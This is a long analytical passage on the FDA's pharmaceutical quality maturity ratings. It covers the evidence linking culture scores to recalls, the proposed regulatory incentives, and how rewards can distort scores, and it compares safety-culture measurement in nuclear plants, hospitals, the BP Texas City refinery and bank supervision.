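In July 2025 the FDA published a white paper, *Quality Management Initiatives in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, arguing that quality pays for itself. In its announcement, the FDA said that the analysis "demonstrates" measurable returns for companies and public health. The paper's central formula, which The FDA Group's *The Economics of Quality* reproduces (the FDA Group is a private consultancy that sells quality services), is:

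TC = F + V + sQ − f(Q)F − g(Q)V

Here TC is total cost, F and V are a plant's fixed and variable costs, and sQ is its spending on quality. f(Q) and g(Q) are the shares of fixed and variable costs that this spending saves. For example, a plant with running costs of $100 million might save $3 million with the first million dollars it spends on quality, $1.5 million with the second and $0.5 million with the third. Its total costs would fall to $98 million, then to $97.5 million, and then rise back to $98 million, so it should stop after the second million.

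The best amount to spend depends on how large the savings are, which the formula can't supply. With smaller savings, it could be zero. The lawyers Claud and Schwartz (2025), in *CDER White Paper Promotes FDA's View of the Benefits of Investing*, object that the FDA relies on case studies and anecdotes where it needed a rigorous statistical analysis. In the case closest to culture, a plant that worked on its culture and basic processes cut product defects by more than 50 percent and waste by 75 percent. In another, a laboratory raised its productivity by 40 to 50 percent with better scheduling software, which has little to do with culture. A collection of success stories like this is unlikely to include plants that spent money on quality and gained nothing.

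Claud and Schwartz also note that the model leaves out the complexities of the drug market. This is a serious omission, because the FDA's own shortage task force had blamed the market for failing to reward reliable plants. If better quality pays for itself through lower costs, why so many plants neglect it is a puzzle. Some managers may not know about the savings, or may be unable to raise the money up front. But if the savings often fall short of the cost of improving quality, companies will need an outside reward, as the task force originally argued.

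The white paper's evidence on public health is even weaker. *Investment in quality management can reduce defects and recalls, FDA says* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the FDA looked at how 50 leading drug and health companies describe their mission, and all 50 emphasised public health. In Schein's terms, these are espoused values. Because every company passes this measure, a regulator cannot use it to identify which ones act on those values.

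### Recalls, shortages and patients

ISPE's finding that plants with more recurring deviations also had more recalls is the closest the industry has come to linking its measures with harm. But ISPE used a single figure from a few plants' records, not a culture score. Fellows and colleagues listed recalls, shortages and defect reports as outcomes for later research. The FDA has published its 2024 maturity scores without reporting any such outcomes alongside them. In June 2026, Twum still described steadier production and more reliable equipment as "potential" benefits of maturity.

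The FDA does use defect reports, but to assess plants rather than to test its maturity scores. Manufacturers send it field alert reports when they find certain problems with drugs already on the market. Citeline's *US FDA's Surveillance Office Using Predictive Analytics To Measure Pharmaceutical Quality* describes a pilot in which the agency analysed 346 of these reports to find plants that tend to investigate problems poorly. This is a promising way to find plants like the hurried one. The FDA also considers field alerts and recalls when it decides which plants to inspect, but the risk factors RAPS lists for those decisions do not include a maturity score.

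Testing the maturity score against recalls would take far more plants than the FDA has assessed. If 10 percent of low-scoring plants and 5 percent of high-scoring plants had a serious recall within two years, researchers would need about 435 plants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At nine plants a year, the FDA would need almost a century to assess all 870. At those recall rates, the 27 plants it had room for in its first three rounds would have about two serious recalls.

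A quicker first step would be to match St. Gallen's plants with published recalls, as Eich and Friedli have already done with published inspection results. With a few hundred plants, the study could detect a very large difference but not a modest one. It would have to use only recalls that came after each plant's ratings, to test whether the scores predict them.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure. The careful plant will probably recall a batch if it discovers a mistake after shipping, whereas the hurried plant sold ten bad lots and recalled none. Counting recalls could therefore make the hurried plant's culture look better. Shortages have a similar problem, because a plant that stops production to fix a fault may cause one. For a fairer test, the FDA could buy drugs from both kinds of plant, measure the active ingredient in its own laboratory, and check whether the plants with low scores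 sold more weak tablets.

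## Rewarding culture, and what rewards do to the score

The FDA's shortage task force wanted a maturity rating because the market gave drug makers little reason to do more than comply. Rewards were therefore part of the plan from the start. By late 2026 the FDA had invited plants to three rounds of assessments, but it had not announced any reward for a high score.

### What the FDA offered and what plants got

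Between 2020 and 2022, the FDA's plans included four main rewards:

- **Easier changes after approval.** A company that wants to change how it makes an approved drug often has to wait for the FDA's permission. An international guideline called ICH Q12 lets it make some changes without waiting if its plants have effective quality systems, and a good maturity score could help to show that they do.
- **Lighter inspection.** The FDA could visit high-scoring plants less often, or inspectors could look at one or two areas and leave sooner.
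- **Preference from buyers.** Hospitals could favour drugs from mature plants, and drug companies could do the same when they choose suppliers of ingredients.
- **Public ratings.** The FDA would publish each plant's rating, as Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Revives Initiative to Identify and Reward Quality Drug Operations* reported in 2022.

The FDA's promises of rewards became vaguer over time. When the agency launched its first pilots, Pink Sheet's *US FDA Launches Quality Maturity Pilot Program That Rewards High-Performing Manufacturers* reported that high scorers "will be accorded regulatory flexibility". Pharmaceutical Executive's *Going Beyond Compliance* (2025) said only that the FDA "may" offer such incentives. The agency's latest call for volunteers, in the Federal Register (2026), offers each plant feedback but no regulatory concession. One of the programme's stated goals is to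 "recognize" advanced plants, but in November 2026 the FDA's programme page still did not explain how.

Buyers can't reward high scores either, because the FDA has published them only without plant names. A plant may show its own score to customers, which could put pressure on others to do the same. If two plants advertise scores of 4.5 and a third participant refuses to tell a buyer its score, the buyer will probably assume it is low.

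Publishing the names might not change much. Duke-Margolis (2023), a health policy institute at Duke University, finds that buyers choose manufacturers largely by lowest price. An official told the FDA's advisory committee in 2022 that buyers do look at recalls, warning letters and past deliveries, but still decide mainly on price. He also saw a risk that buyers would use the ratings to find low-rated plants that charge less. Some buyers see no need for a rating because they assume any FDA-approved drug is good enough, according to RAPS.

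### Do manufacturers want a reward?

At an FDA workshop in May 2022, 223 people answered a poll about the biggest potential benefit for plants that take part. Finding opportunities for improvement came first with 52 percent, followed by better insight into the supply chain with 25 percent. Only 17 percent chose regulatory incentives. According to the FDA's transcript of the meeting, Adam Fisher, the official who presented the poll, was surprised because people regularly pressed the agency about incentives.

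The poll is a poor guide to what would make a manufacturer sign up. Only 46 percent of the people who registered for the workshop were manufacturers, and the rest included consultants, academics and government employees. The biggest benefit of a programme also may not decide whether a plant joins. A manager may value advice most and still stay away because she can get it elsewhere.

ISPE (2023) argues in its comments to the FDA that companies already using an industry programme, or one of their own, see little advantage in the FDA's version without regulatory incentives. ISPE runs such a programme, so it has an interest in the matter, but only the FDA can offer fewer FDA inspections as an incentive. Among other incentives, ISPE asks for advance notice of inspections, less paperwork for changes, and credit for taking part in industry programmes.

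No single reward suits every company. While consulting PDA's task force, the FDA said it had heard mixed views on whether fewer inspections would be a meaningful incentive, and that regulatory flexibility does not apply to all types of manufacturer. A plant that plans to keep making the same tablet the same way gains nothing from permission to change its process faster.

### Why manufacturers hold back

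Companies worry about who will see a bad report. Arnold & Porter advises them to consider whether a report could be released under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and make the company look worse than it is. The FDA's disclosure rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, commit the agency to "the fullest possible disclosure" of its records but protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A plant could argue that a list of its weaknesses is confidential, but it could not be sure of winning.

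In its 2023 white paper, the FDA says any comparison between plants would not identify them. That assurance covers what the agency chooses to publish, but not records a competitor's lawyer might request. PDA's task force wanted each plant to own its report and decide who sees it. The biotechnology trade group BIO (2022) wanted an independent assessor to keep the ratings. That would be safer for companies, since the FDA can't release a record it doesn't hold, but the agency would have a harder time checking whether the ratings predict anything.

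A confidential rating can still hurt the company that receives it. American regulators give banks confidential ratings from 1 to 5, which can lead to limits on a bank's growth or dividends. FDA officials cited both these ratings and the public five-star ratings of nursing homes as models, but did not choose between them.

A second worry is that a low score will attract inspectors. The FDA says it keeps assessments separate from enforcement, but lighter inspection for some plants can still mean heavier inspection for others. Suppose the FDA has enough inspectors to visit 200 plants once every two years, or 100 visits a year. If it visits the 100 high scorers only once every four years, it has 75 visits a year left for the other 100 plants, so it can inspect each of them every 16 months instead of every 24. If that second group includes plants without a score, staying out of a voluntary programme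 will mean more frequent inspections.

Companies therefore fear a second tier of unofficial requirements. BIO asked the FDA to make clear that it would not penalise unrated plants, and argued that the flexibility in ICH Q12 should be open to any plant with a good compliance record. This is reasonable, because the guideline already exists and reserving its benefits for plants with a maturity score would take something away from everyone else. The FDA replies in the white paper that maturity is "NOT an additional burden or requirement", since most plants already have some of the practices. That doesn't settle whether a plant with good practices but no score would lose out.

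Cost is a particular concern for small companies. Eglovitch reported that the Bulk Pharmaceuticals Task Force, a trade group, feared that large companies could hire people to run a maturity programme while small ones left the market. That could make shortages worse. When a committee member raised a similar concern in 2022, an FDA official answered that backup suppliers and larger stocks cost less than the disruptions they prevent. Even if this is true overall, the company pays for the backup supplier, while hospitals and patients get much of the benefit.

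A public rating, though meant to prevent shortages, could also disrupt supply directly. ISPE warned that buyers might rush to highly rated plants that cannot meet the demand. Suppose three plants supply 40, 30 and 30 percent of a drug. The two smaller plants have higher ratings, and each can raise its output by a tenth. If every buyer leaves the largest plant, the other two can replace only 6 of the missing 40 percentage points. Buyers would probably notice before it got that far, but the rating would still have pushed them towards a shortage.

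### The medical-device scheme

The FDA has gone further with medical device makers. In 2018 it ran a pilot called Case for Quality with the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a public-private partnership. The pilot later became the permanent Voluntary Improvement Program. Device makers must already comply with the FDA's quality rules, which the FDA calls a baseline. A participating site pays an outside team to appraise it using a general model of business maturity. Pilot sites also submitted performance figures and reported progress every quarter, according to the FDA's *Voluntary Improvement Program* (2023).

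These sites got concessions in return. The FDA took their appraisals into account, along with their compliance history, when it decided which sites to inspect first. Officials told the 2022 committee that participants also got faster decisions on changes to approved devices. ISACA's *FDA Announces Formal Support for Voluntary Improvement Program* adds that they can use a modified format for the manufacturing section of some applications. (ISACA is the professional association behind the maturity model.)

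The appraisers do not issue a rating or certificate. RAPS reported that, under the draft policy, a site may benefit if it shows sustained capability or if its appraisal results improve. This gives a site less reason to exaggerate than a public ranking would, but rewarding improvement also gives it a reason to look weak in its first appraisal.

Drug makers' groups have asked the FDA to copy the scheme. An official said the agency was learning from the scheme but might not want outside appraisers paid by the companies. The official also said that the different rules for drugs and devices allow different incentives.

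The reported results are very good. MDIC's *Voluntary Improvement Program (VIP)* reports that over 86 percent of participants say the appraisal benefited product quality, and over 90 percent had a positive experience. CMMI Institute's *What is the Voluntary Improvement Program?* advertises that participants have reported a 95 percent reduction in complaints per million. But the institute sells the appraisals, and the FDA's account of the pilot neither gives the number of participants nor compares them with similar sites that stayed out.

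Volunteering alone could explain the 86 percent. Suppose an appraisal would help only half of all device makers, and managers can guess with 86 percent accuracy whether it would help theirs. If those who expect to benefit join and the rest don't, 86 percent of participants will benefit. Among the companies that stayed out, the appraisal would have helped only 14 percent. A regulator that relied on the participants' answers and made the scheme compulsory would expect it to help 86 percent of companies, but it would help only half.

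The fall in complaints needs a different explanation, and some of it could be luck if sites joined after an unusually bad year. Suppose sites average 100 complaints per million, and lasting differences between sites are as large as random yearly variation. A site that joins after a year with 140 complaints per million can expect about 120 the next year even if it changes nothing, a fall of 14 percent. Luck is unlikely to produce a 95 percent fall across many sites, but that figure may be one site's best result. The FDA could find out what the appraisals achieve by having half of the applicants start a year later and comparing the two halves in the meantime.

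### How a reward can spoil the score

Once a score is worth money, plants have a reason to improve their presentation, meaning anything that raises the score without changing how people treat a doubtful batch. Coaching staff before the interviews is one example. A simple model shows how much damage this can do:

score = culture + presentation + noise

If the three parts are independent, culture has a variance of 1, and noise (such as disagreement between assessors) has a variance of 0.5, the correlation between score and culture is 1 ÷ √(1.5 + the variance of presentation). If all plants present themselves equally well, that variance is 0 and the correlation is 0.82. A reward that leads only some plants to hire coaches might raise the variance of presentation to 2, which would lower the correlation to 0.53.

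| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of presentation | 0 | 2 |
| Correlation between score and culture | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Share of variation in scores due to culture | 67% | 29% |
| Chance that the higher-scoring of two plants has the better culture | 80% | 68% |
| Share of the top-scoring tenth with below-average culture | 1% | 14% |

The last two rows also assume that all three parts follow a normal distribution. If the reward is lighter inspection, the final row is the most worrying, because about one in seven of the plants that earn it would have a worse culture than average.

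Even if the FDA trained assessors well enough to eliminate the noise, the correlation would rise only from 0.53 to 0.58. Presentation distorts the ranking when some plants can afford better coaches than others, which is one reason for small companies to worry. If all plants hire equally good coaches, they waste money and stay in the same order, but too many will pass a fixed threshold such as level 4.

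The variance of 2 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much presentation affects maturity scores. But a market for preparation already exists. Shabas Solutions, the contractor that assessed foreign ingredient makers in the FDA's early pilot, has since carried out a "readiness" assessment of several plants for a large drug company. Its staff write in Pharmaceutical Executive that companies should compare their plants, choose the ones best placed to take part, and deal with potential bad ratings before enrolling. They also predict that the finished programme could "substantially disadvantage" low scorers and companies that stay out, a prediction that could bring Shabas more business.

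### When the model fails

Preparation can also make a plant better. The Shabas paper recommends new procedures, which can take a few months, and new technology, which can take years. If the hurried plant replaces its worn-out equipment to impress the assessors, it keeps the new equipment after the assessment. If half of every plant's extra presentation turned into real practice, the correlation between the score and the plant's *new* culture would be 0.87, higher than before the reward. If less than about 35 percent did, the reward would make the score less accurate.

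That share probably depends on what assessors ask for. A developer can rehearse answers in an afternoon without changing anything else. But if assessors read a random sample of old investigations, the easiest way to do well next time is to investigate properly.

The model also assumes that presentation and culture are unrelated. If worse plants work harder on their presentation because they have more to hide, giving a correlation of −0.3 between the two, the score's correlation with culture falls from 0.53 to 0.35. If well-run plants are also better at explaining themselves, giving a correlation of +0.3, the score's correlation with culture rises to 0.68.

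Finally, a reward may be worthwhile even if it makes the score less accurate. The FDA wants fewer shortages, and an accurate ranking is only a means to that. If a reward leads a thousand plants to maintain their machines properly, patients gain even if the assessors can no longer tell which plant is best. But the FDA would then need other evidence that the plants had improved, because higher scores could come from either better maintenance or better coaching.

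### Learning or reward

A score is most useful for learning when little else depends on it, because managers can then be open with assessors and ignore any bad advice. Rewarding high scores makes errors more harmful, because a good plant with a wrong score can lose customers and a bad one can avoid an inspection. Rewards therefore require stronger evidence that the score predicts failures. The studies of drug plants come nowhere near proving that it does, although Fisher told the 2022 committee that maturity information is "the proven leading indicator of quality issues".

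Using the score only for learning still doesn't solve the task force's original problem, which is that the market doesn't reward quality. The FDA could reward plants for taking part regardless of their score, which would remove the reason to exaggerate. But then the hurried plant would get the same reward as the careful one for a week of interviews.

Another option is to pay for results. Premier, a hospital purchasing group, fears that a maturity rating would have unintended consequences but supports paying manufacturers that reliably meet hospitals' supply requirements (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Premier Comments to FDA on Quality Program for Drug Manufacturing*, 2023). Coaching staff won't make up for a missing order, but a plant can still ship a doubtful batch on time, so buyers would also need to test some of the drugs.

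The FDA has so far used its assessments for learning, but it may add rewards later. If it does, it will have to test the score again. The plants it assessed in 2024 had little to gain from a polished presentation, so a score that worked well for them might fail once a good result meant fewer inspections or more sales.

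## Evidence from nuclear power, hospitals, industry and banks

Few drug plants have maturity scores, and nobody has followed those plants for long. Nuclear operators, refineries and hospitals have surveyed workers about safety for decades and keep records of what went wrong, so researchers can check whether workplaces with poor survey scores later have more accidents. On average they do, but the relationship is weak, and accidents also lower the scores.

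### Nuclear plants

In the summer of 2010, workers at almost every US nuclear plant took the same safety culture survey. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared the answers with each plant's operating record. Two of the three researchers worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and the third worked for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that owns the survey data.

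The researchers sent the survey to about 100 randomly chosen people at each site and asked them to rate 110 statements from 1 to 7. They received 2,876 usable replies from 63 sites, an average of 46 per site. They dropped 50 statements that were confusing, repetitive or unrelated to the others, and sorted the remaining 60 into nine topics, such as management commitment and willingness to raise concerns. A site's culture score was the average of its workers' answers.

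People at the same plant disagreed so much that, the published statistics imply, differences between plants accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in individual scores. Averaging 46 people's scores removes much of this noise and gives the site scores a reliability of about 0.73, where 1 would mean no noise. One topic, personal responsibility, had a reliability of only about 0.30. Nearly everyone at every plant strongly agreed with statements like "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns".

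The table shows how the overall score correlated with 11 measures of performance. A negative number means plants with better scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with a cultural cause | −0.39* | −0.20 |
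| – of these, human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| – of these, finding and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring cultural problems | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

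The score was significantly related to six measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, and accounted for 7 to 20 percent of the variation between plants in each of those measures. That is more than most of the drug-industry studies found. Shutdowns and chemical impurities don't depend on anyone's opinion of the culture. But the inspection findings are less independent, because an inspector who thinks a plant has a poor culture may be quicker to blame culture for a fault.

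Morrow and colleagues conclude that staff accidents were the only measure unrelated to safety culture. The 2011 figures don't support this very well. Culture's correlation with accidents was −0.25, which just missed statistical significance, while its correlation with recurring cultural problems was −0.26, which just reached it. With only 63 plants, such a small difference means little. For example, the correlation with shutdowns was −0.27, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.02 to −0.49.

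The results for single topics were even less stable. Workers' ratings of their training had the strongest correlation with shutdowns in 2010 (−0.46) but almost none with shutdowns in 2011 (−0.09). The researchers report that all nine topics together accounted for 23 to 52 percent of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. Nine unrelated topics would account for about 15 percent by chance in a sample of 63, and adjusting for this lowers the range to 10 to 43 percent.

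The 2011 correlations may not show that the survey can predict trouble, even though it came first, because plants that have trouble one year often have trouble the next. The survey's correlation with the number of shutdowns was −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. If the numbers of shutdowns in the two years had a correlation of 0.7, we would expect about −0.26 in 2011 (−0.37 × 0.7), even if the survey responses contained no further information about the future.

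This carry-over explains less well why some measures, such as lost production and the level of NRC oversight, correlated more strongly with culture in 2011 than in 2010. Morrow and colleagues suggest that problems at a plant with a weak culture add up until the regulator has to respond. That is plausible, but the stronger correlations could also be due to chance. The researchers did not look at outcomes from 2009, so they could not check whether the survey results correlated as strongly with earlier problems as with later ones.

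### Do poor scores come before injuries or after them?

There are more studies of ordinary workplace injuries. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) pooled the results of many of these studies in a meta-analysis. The correlation between safety climate and accidents was −0.14 among individual workers and −0.39 among groups, such as work teams or whole sites.

Part of the difference arises because averaging over a group removes much of the luck in who gets hurt and much of the noise in individual answers. The group figure is more relevant to regulators, because they supervise organisations, and it is more encouraging than Guldenmund's estimate of 0.20 at best. However, it comes from only 421 groups in 13 samples and is corrected for unreliable surveys. A regulator has to use the survey as it is, and the uncorrected correlation was −0.34, which accounts for about 12 percent of the variation.

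Common-method bias does not seem to explain the correlation between safety climate and injuries. Christian and colleagues found that, for groups, the correlation was −0.42 with injuries from medical or government records and −0.21 with injuries that workers reported themselves, although only two studies used self-reports. The bias would produce the opposite pattern, because it inflates correlations when workers report both the climate and their own injuries. It is a bigger concern for studies of safe *behaviour*, which find correlations with climate of about 0.5 but mostly ask workers to rate their own conduct.

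Official records have a different flaw, which is that workers don't report every injury. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a government audit suggesting that workers fail to report up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. Workers in a bad safety climate have more reason not to report injuries. A bad site that records 10 of its 30 injuries would look safer than a good site that has 12 and records them all.

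Beus and colleagues also separated studies by timing, which Christian and colleagues had not done. The correlation between safety climate and injuries was −0.24 in the 11 samples that measured climate first and −0.29 in the 10 samples that counted injuries first. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the two relationships may well be equally strong, although Beus and colleagues describe injuries as the better predictor. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found a stronger correlation when climate was measured first (−0.33 compared with −0.22), but it mixed individuals with groups.

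It makes sense that the relationship runs both ways. Workers who think their managers don't care about safety may take more risks, and workers who have watched a colleague lose a finger will probably think less of their managers. Some surveys also ask how dangerous the job is, which is different from how seriously managers take safety. Beus and colleagues found that surveys with more of these irrelevant questions correlated more strongly with *past* injuries but no better with future ones. So a survey can seem to work well because its questions remind people of accidents they have already seen.

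The correlation between safety climate and later injuries also weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods. That could be because the climate shifts as managers leave and equipment changes.

A correlation of −0.24 is of some use for choosing where to inspect. If both measures follow a normal distribution and a regulator inspects the fifth of sites with the lowest climate scores, it will reach about 30 percent of the sites that go on to be in the worst fifth for injuries, compared with 20 percent if it chose at random. It would still miss about 70 percent of the worst sites, and it would be very hard to justify punishing a company on this evidence alone.

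### Hospitals

Hospital surveys have often relied on staff's own answers instead of independently measured outcomes. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* (El-Jardali, Dimassi and colleagues, 2011) analysed answers from 6,807 staff at 68 Lebanese hospitals. It used a common American questionnaire that covers 12 aspects of culture, and treated two of these as outcomes: how often staff report events, and their overall impression of patient safety. The other two outcomes were the grade staff gave their own unit and the number of events they said they had reported.

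All four outcome measures came from the same people, on the same form, as the ratings of culture, which is a plain case of common-method bias. The correlations between the other ten aspects and the reported frequency of event reporting ranged from 0.11 for staffing to 0.38 for feedback about errors. Some of that relationship may be real, since people have more reason to report a mistake if somebody tells them what happened next. But the study can't show how much is real, and it has no data on whether patients were harmed.

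The number of reports is ambiguous, like any count of near misses. About 60 percent of staff had reported no events in the past year, while more than 70 percent rated their unit's safety as excellent or very good. Staff who had reported more than five events rated openness higher than those who had reported none, but rated handovers between shifts and units lower.

Two American studies avoided the problem by using hospital records of complications that good care can often prevent. *Exploring Relationships Between Hospital Patient Safety Culture and Adverse Events* (Mardon, Khanna and colleagues, 2010) tested 15 relationships between culture and complications in 179 hospitals. Seven were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. *Relationship of Safety Climate and Safety Performance in Hospitals* (Singer, Lin and colleagues, 2009) found a similar pattern in 91 hospitals, but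 only the views of frontline staff were related to the rate of complications, not those of senior managers. The drug-industry surveys had already shown that executives see a better culture than other staff do, and Singer's result suggests that the other staff's views are the better ones to measure.

Both studies looked at a single point in time, so they can't show that a better culture prevents complications. Studies that follow changes over time have had mixed results. Bethune and colleagues cite one in which culture scores and care both improved, some in which only the scores improved, and others in which care improved but scores stayed the same. Morrow and colleagues describe an Australian hospital where groups that behaved more safely had fewer staff accidents the following year, but groups with a better safety climate did not.

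A survey may still help by starting a discussion. In the English units that Bethune and colleagues studied, outside facilitators discussed the results first with managers and then with staff. Scores in most units hardly changed over the next 12 to 18 months, but staff said the discussions gave them a safe place to raise problems. One general practice introduced a daily handover book and began to analyse serious incidents more thoroughly. An inspector could check both changes, though the survey mostly did not detect them.

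### Texas City and the wrong kind of safety

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The board investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies.

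BP had paid close attention to personal safety, which means preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, but less to process safety, which means keeping dangerous chemicals and energy under control. *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019), which summarises the board's findings, lists as one of the causes that BP's managers measured and rewarded personal safety rather than process safety. The refinery also discouraged people from reporting bad news. According to an inquiry that Izundu quotes, BP took its improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were under control.

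A falling injury rate can hide a rising risk of disaster because disasters are rare. Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year and a 2 percent annual chance of an explosion. If its managers cut injuries to 10 but let the chance of an explosion double to 4 percent, the year still has a 96 percent chance of passing without one, and the managers may receive a safety bonus for the drop in injuries.

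Other information about the refinery's safety was available besides its injury rate. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) reports that 23 people had died there in the 30 years before the disaster, and that the refinery had released hazardous materials many times. The workplace safety regulator also relied on the wrong measure. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that the regulator mainly chose sites with high injury rates to inspect, and had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

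After the explosion, the Chemical Safety Board urged BP to set up an independent inquiry into its safety culture. BP appointed and paid for an 11-member panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The other members included a union official, a retired head of the US Navy's nuclear programme and an expert on software safety. BP could comment on the facts in the report but not decide its conclusions.

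The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel conducted interviews, visited the refineries, surveyed the workforce and reviewed documents (Rodriguez et al., 2011). Its survey asked specifically about process safety, so workers could not base their answers on personal safety measures such as hard hats and handrails. In its report, the panel warned that people "can forget to be afraid" and may become complacent after a long period without an accident (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

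Most inquiries of this kind suffer from hindsight. Investigators who arrive after an explosion expect to find a bad culture, and they seldom examine similar sites where nothing exploded. The Baker panel did better because it studied all five of BP's US refineries. It found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. The findings were a good reason to fix every refinery, but only Texas City had had a disaster of that kind, so a regulator with the same findings in 2004 could not have known from them which refinery would explode.

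Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, compared workers' answers to a process safety survey with fires, spills and property damage in the year before the survey and the year after. The answers came from 7,728 workers at 62 sites of one manufacturer. The survey had 12 statements, two of them from the Baker panel's survey. One of those two, that people promptly correct safety problems, was related to fires and spills in both years. The other, that operators have the power to shut equipment down when a safety device fails, was not related to any of the incidents measured.

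The statement with the strongest correlation was "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site." Its correlation with small fires was −0.40 for the year before and −0.44 for the year after. A tidy site may be safer because leaks are easier to see, or because managers who pay for cleaning also pay for repairs. Workers can also judge tidiness by looking around, whereas many may not know whether their employer has a good system for preventing "non-conformance with standards".

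These results warrant some caution because the study tested 288 correlations, between 12 statements and 24 counts of incidents, and found 15 statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 14. But 14 of the 15 involved just two statements, housekeeping and prompt correction, and chance results would probably be more scattered. On the whole, the survey correlated with later incidents about as strongly as with earlier ones. The study could not test the survey against the incidents that matter most, those with more than $150,000 of damage, because they were too rare to analyse.

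### How the US nuclear regulator judges culture

Regulators who want to act on culture therefore need more than a survey. *Measuring Safety Culture Using an Integrative Approach* (van Nunen, Reniers and Ponnet, 2022) recommends combining several methods, since each has its own weaknesses, and adapting them to the organisation. The NRC starts with its inspectors' findings and looks for their causes in the culture.

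It adopted this approach after a near-disaster in Ohio. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the high-pressure cooling water. The NRC had considered the plant a good performer. The owner's investigation blamed managers for focusing on production and doing the minimum the rules required, which also roughly describes the hurried drug plant.

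The NRC kept Davis-Besse closed for two years. When it let the plant restart in 2004, it ordered the owner to pay for independent assessments, including of safety culture, every year for five years. In 2006 it added safety culture to its routine oversight of all plants.

Morrow and colleagues describe how the system worked as of 2011. For example, if a worker did maintenance without an approved work order, the inspector recorded the finding and identified what contributed to it most. If that was the plant's generally poor control of work, the inspector tagged the finding accordingly. The tags covered three areas: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and whether staff felt free to raise concerns.

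In the first two areas, four findings with the same tag within 12 months make a "theme". If the NRC then decides the plant isn't doing enough about the theme, it declares a "substantive cross-cutting issue", a formal notice that the plant has a recurring problem. The NRC separately uses the plant's overall performance to decide how closely to supervise it, on a five-step scale that ends with a shutdown.

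Three situations could lead to a culture assessment under the 2006 rules:

- If the same substantive issue appeared in three assessments in a row, the NRC could ask the plant to assess its own culture.
- If a plant's performance fell to the third step of the scale, the NRC checked whether the plant had considered culture as a cause. If the plant had missed it, the agency could ask for an independent assessment.
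- If performance fell to the fourth step, the NRC expected the plant to bring in outsiders to assess its culture, and sent its own team to make a separate assessment.

This method has a big advantage over a survey because each tag is attached to a specific event, such as the missing work order, so the plant can dispute the tag and a second inspector can check it. The company also can't improve its result by coaching staff to give better answers. But the tags depend on what inspectors happen to find, so a plant that is inspected more will probably get more tags, even if its culture is no worse. In 2010 the number of tagged findings ranged from 1 to 49 per site.

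The tags also seem to be poor at detecting fear, because a concern that nobody raised leaves no trace in the files. At the end of both 2010 and 2011, no plant in the country had a substantive issue in the area of raising concerns. Yet workers at one site made up to 66 complaints to the NRC in 2010, when the average was about six. Complaints can have many causes, but some workers go to the regulator because they don't trust their managers.

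The NRC's legal power over culture is indirect. Its 2011 policy statement describes a good safety culture, but Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complains that the statement encourages companies to have one without requiring it. The agency can punish violations, forbid retaliation against workers who report problems, and attach conditions to a plant's restart, as it did at Davis-Besse. It cannot fine a company for a low survey score, and Morrow and colleagues point out that nobody has established what score would count as unhealthy.

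Evidence that this oversight improves safety is limited. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2017) credits the NRC with repeatedly stepping in to restore a good culture at plants, which is notable praise from an advocacy group that often criticises the agency. It also accuses the NRC of failing to build a good culture among its own staff. But nobody has compared plants that had to assess their culture with similar plants that did not. Such a comparison would be difficult because the NRC asks for assessments at plants that are already doing badly, and many of those would improve anyway.

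### Bank supervisors in the boardroom

Bank supervisors became interested in culture after the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that had met capital requirements collapsed. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, went furthest. In 2011 it set up a team that included organisational psychologists to examine how the leaders of banks, insurers and pension funds make decisions.

The team reads board minutes and other documents, sends questionnaires, interviews directors and staff, and sits in on board meetings. At the meetings, the psychologists watch who speaks, who interrupts, whether anyone disagrees with the chief executive, and what happens to a director who does. They compare this with what people said in the interviews. If all the directors say they welcome challenge but nobody asks a question during a two-hour discussion of a risky takeover, the supervisor has learned something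 a survey would probably have missed.

In Schein's terms, the team observes artefacts, asks about espoused values and tries to infer the assumptions beneath them. The directors know they are being watched, so they may stage a disagreement or be more polite than usual. But it is hard for a whole group to change its habits for an afternoon, and the team can compare what it sees with the minutes of earlier meetings. Inference is a bigger problem, because two psychologists could watch the same silent directors and one could conclude that they are afraid, the other that they had settled the matter beforehand.

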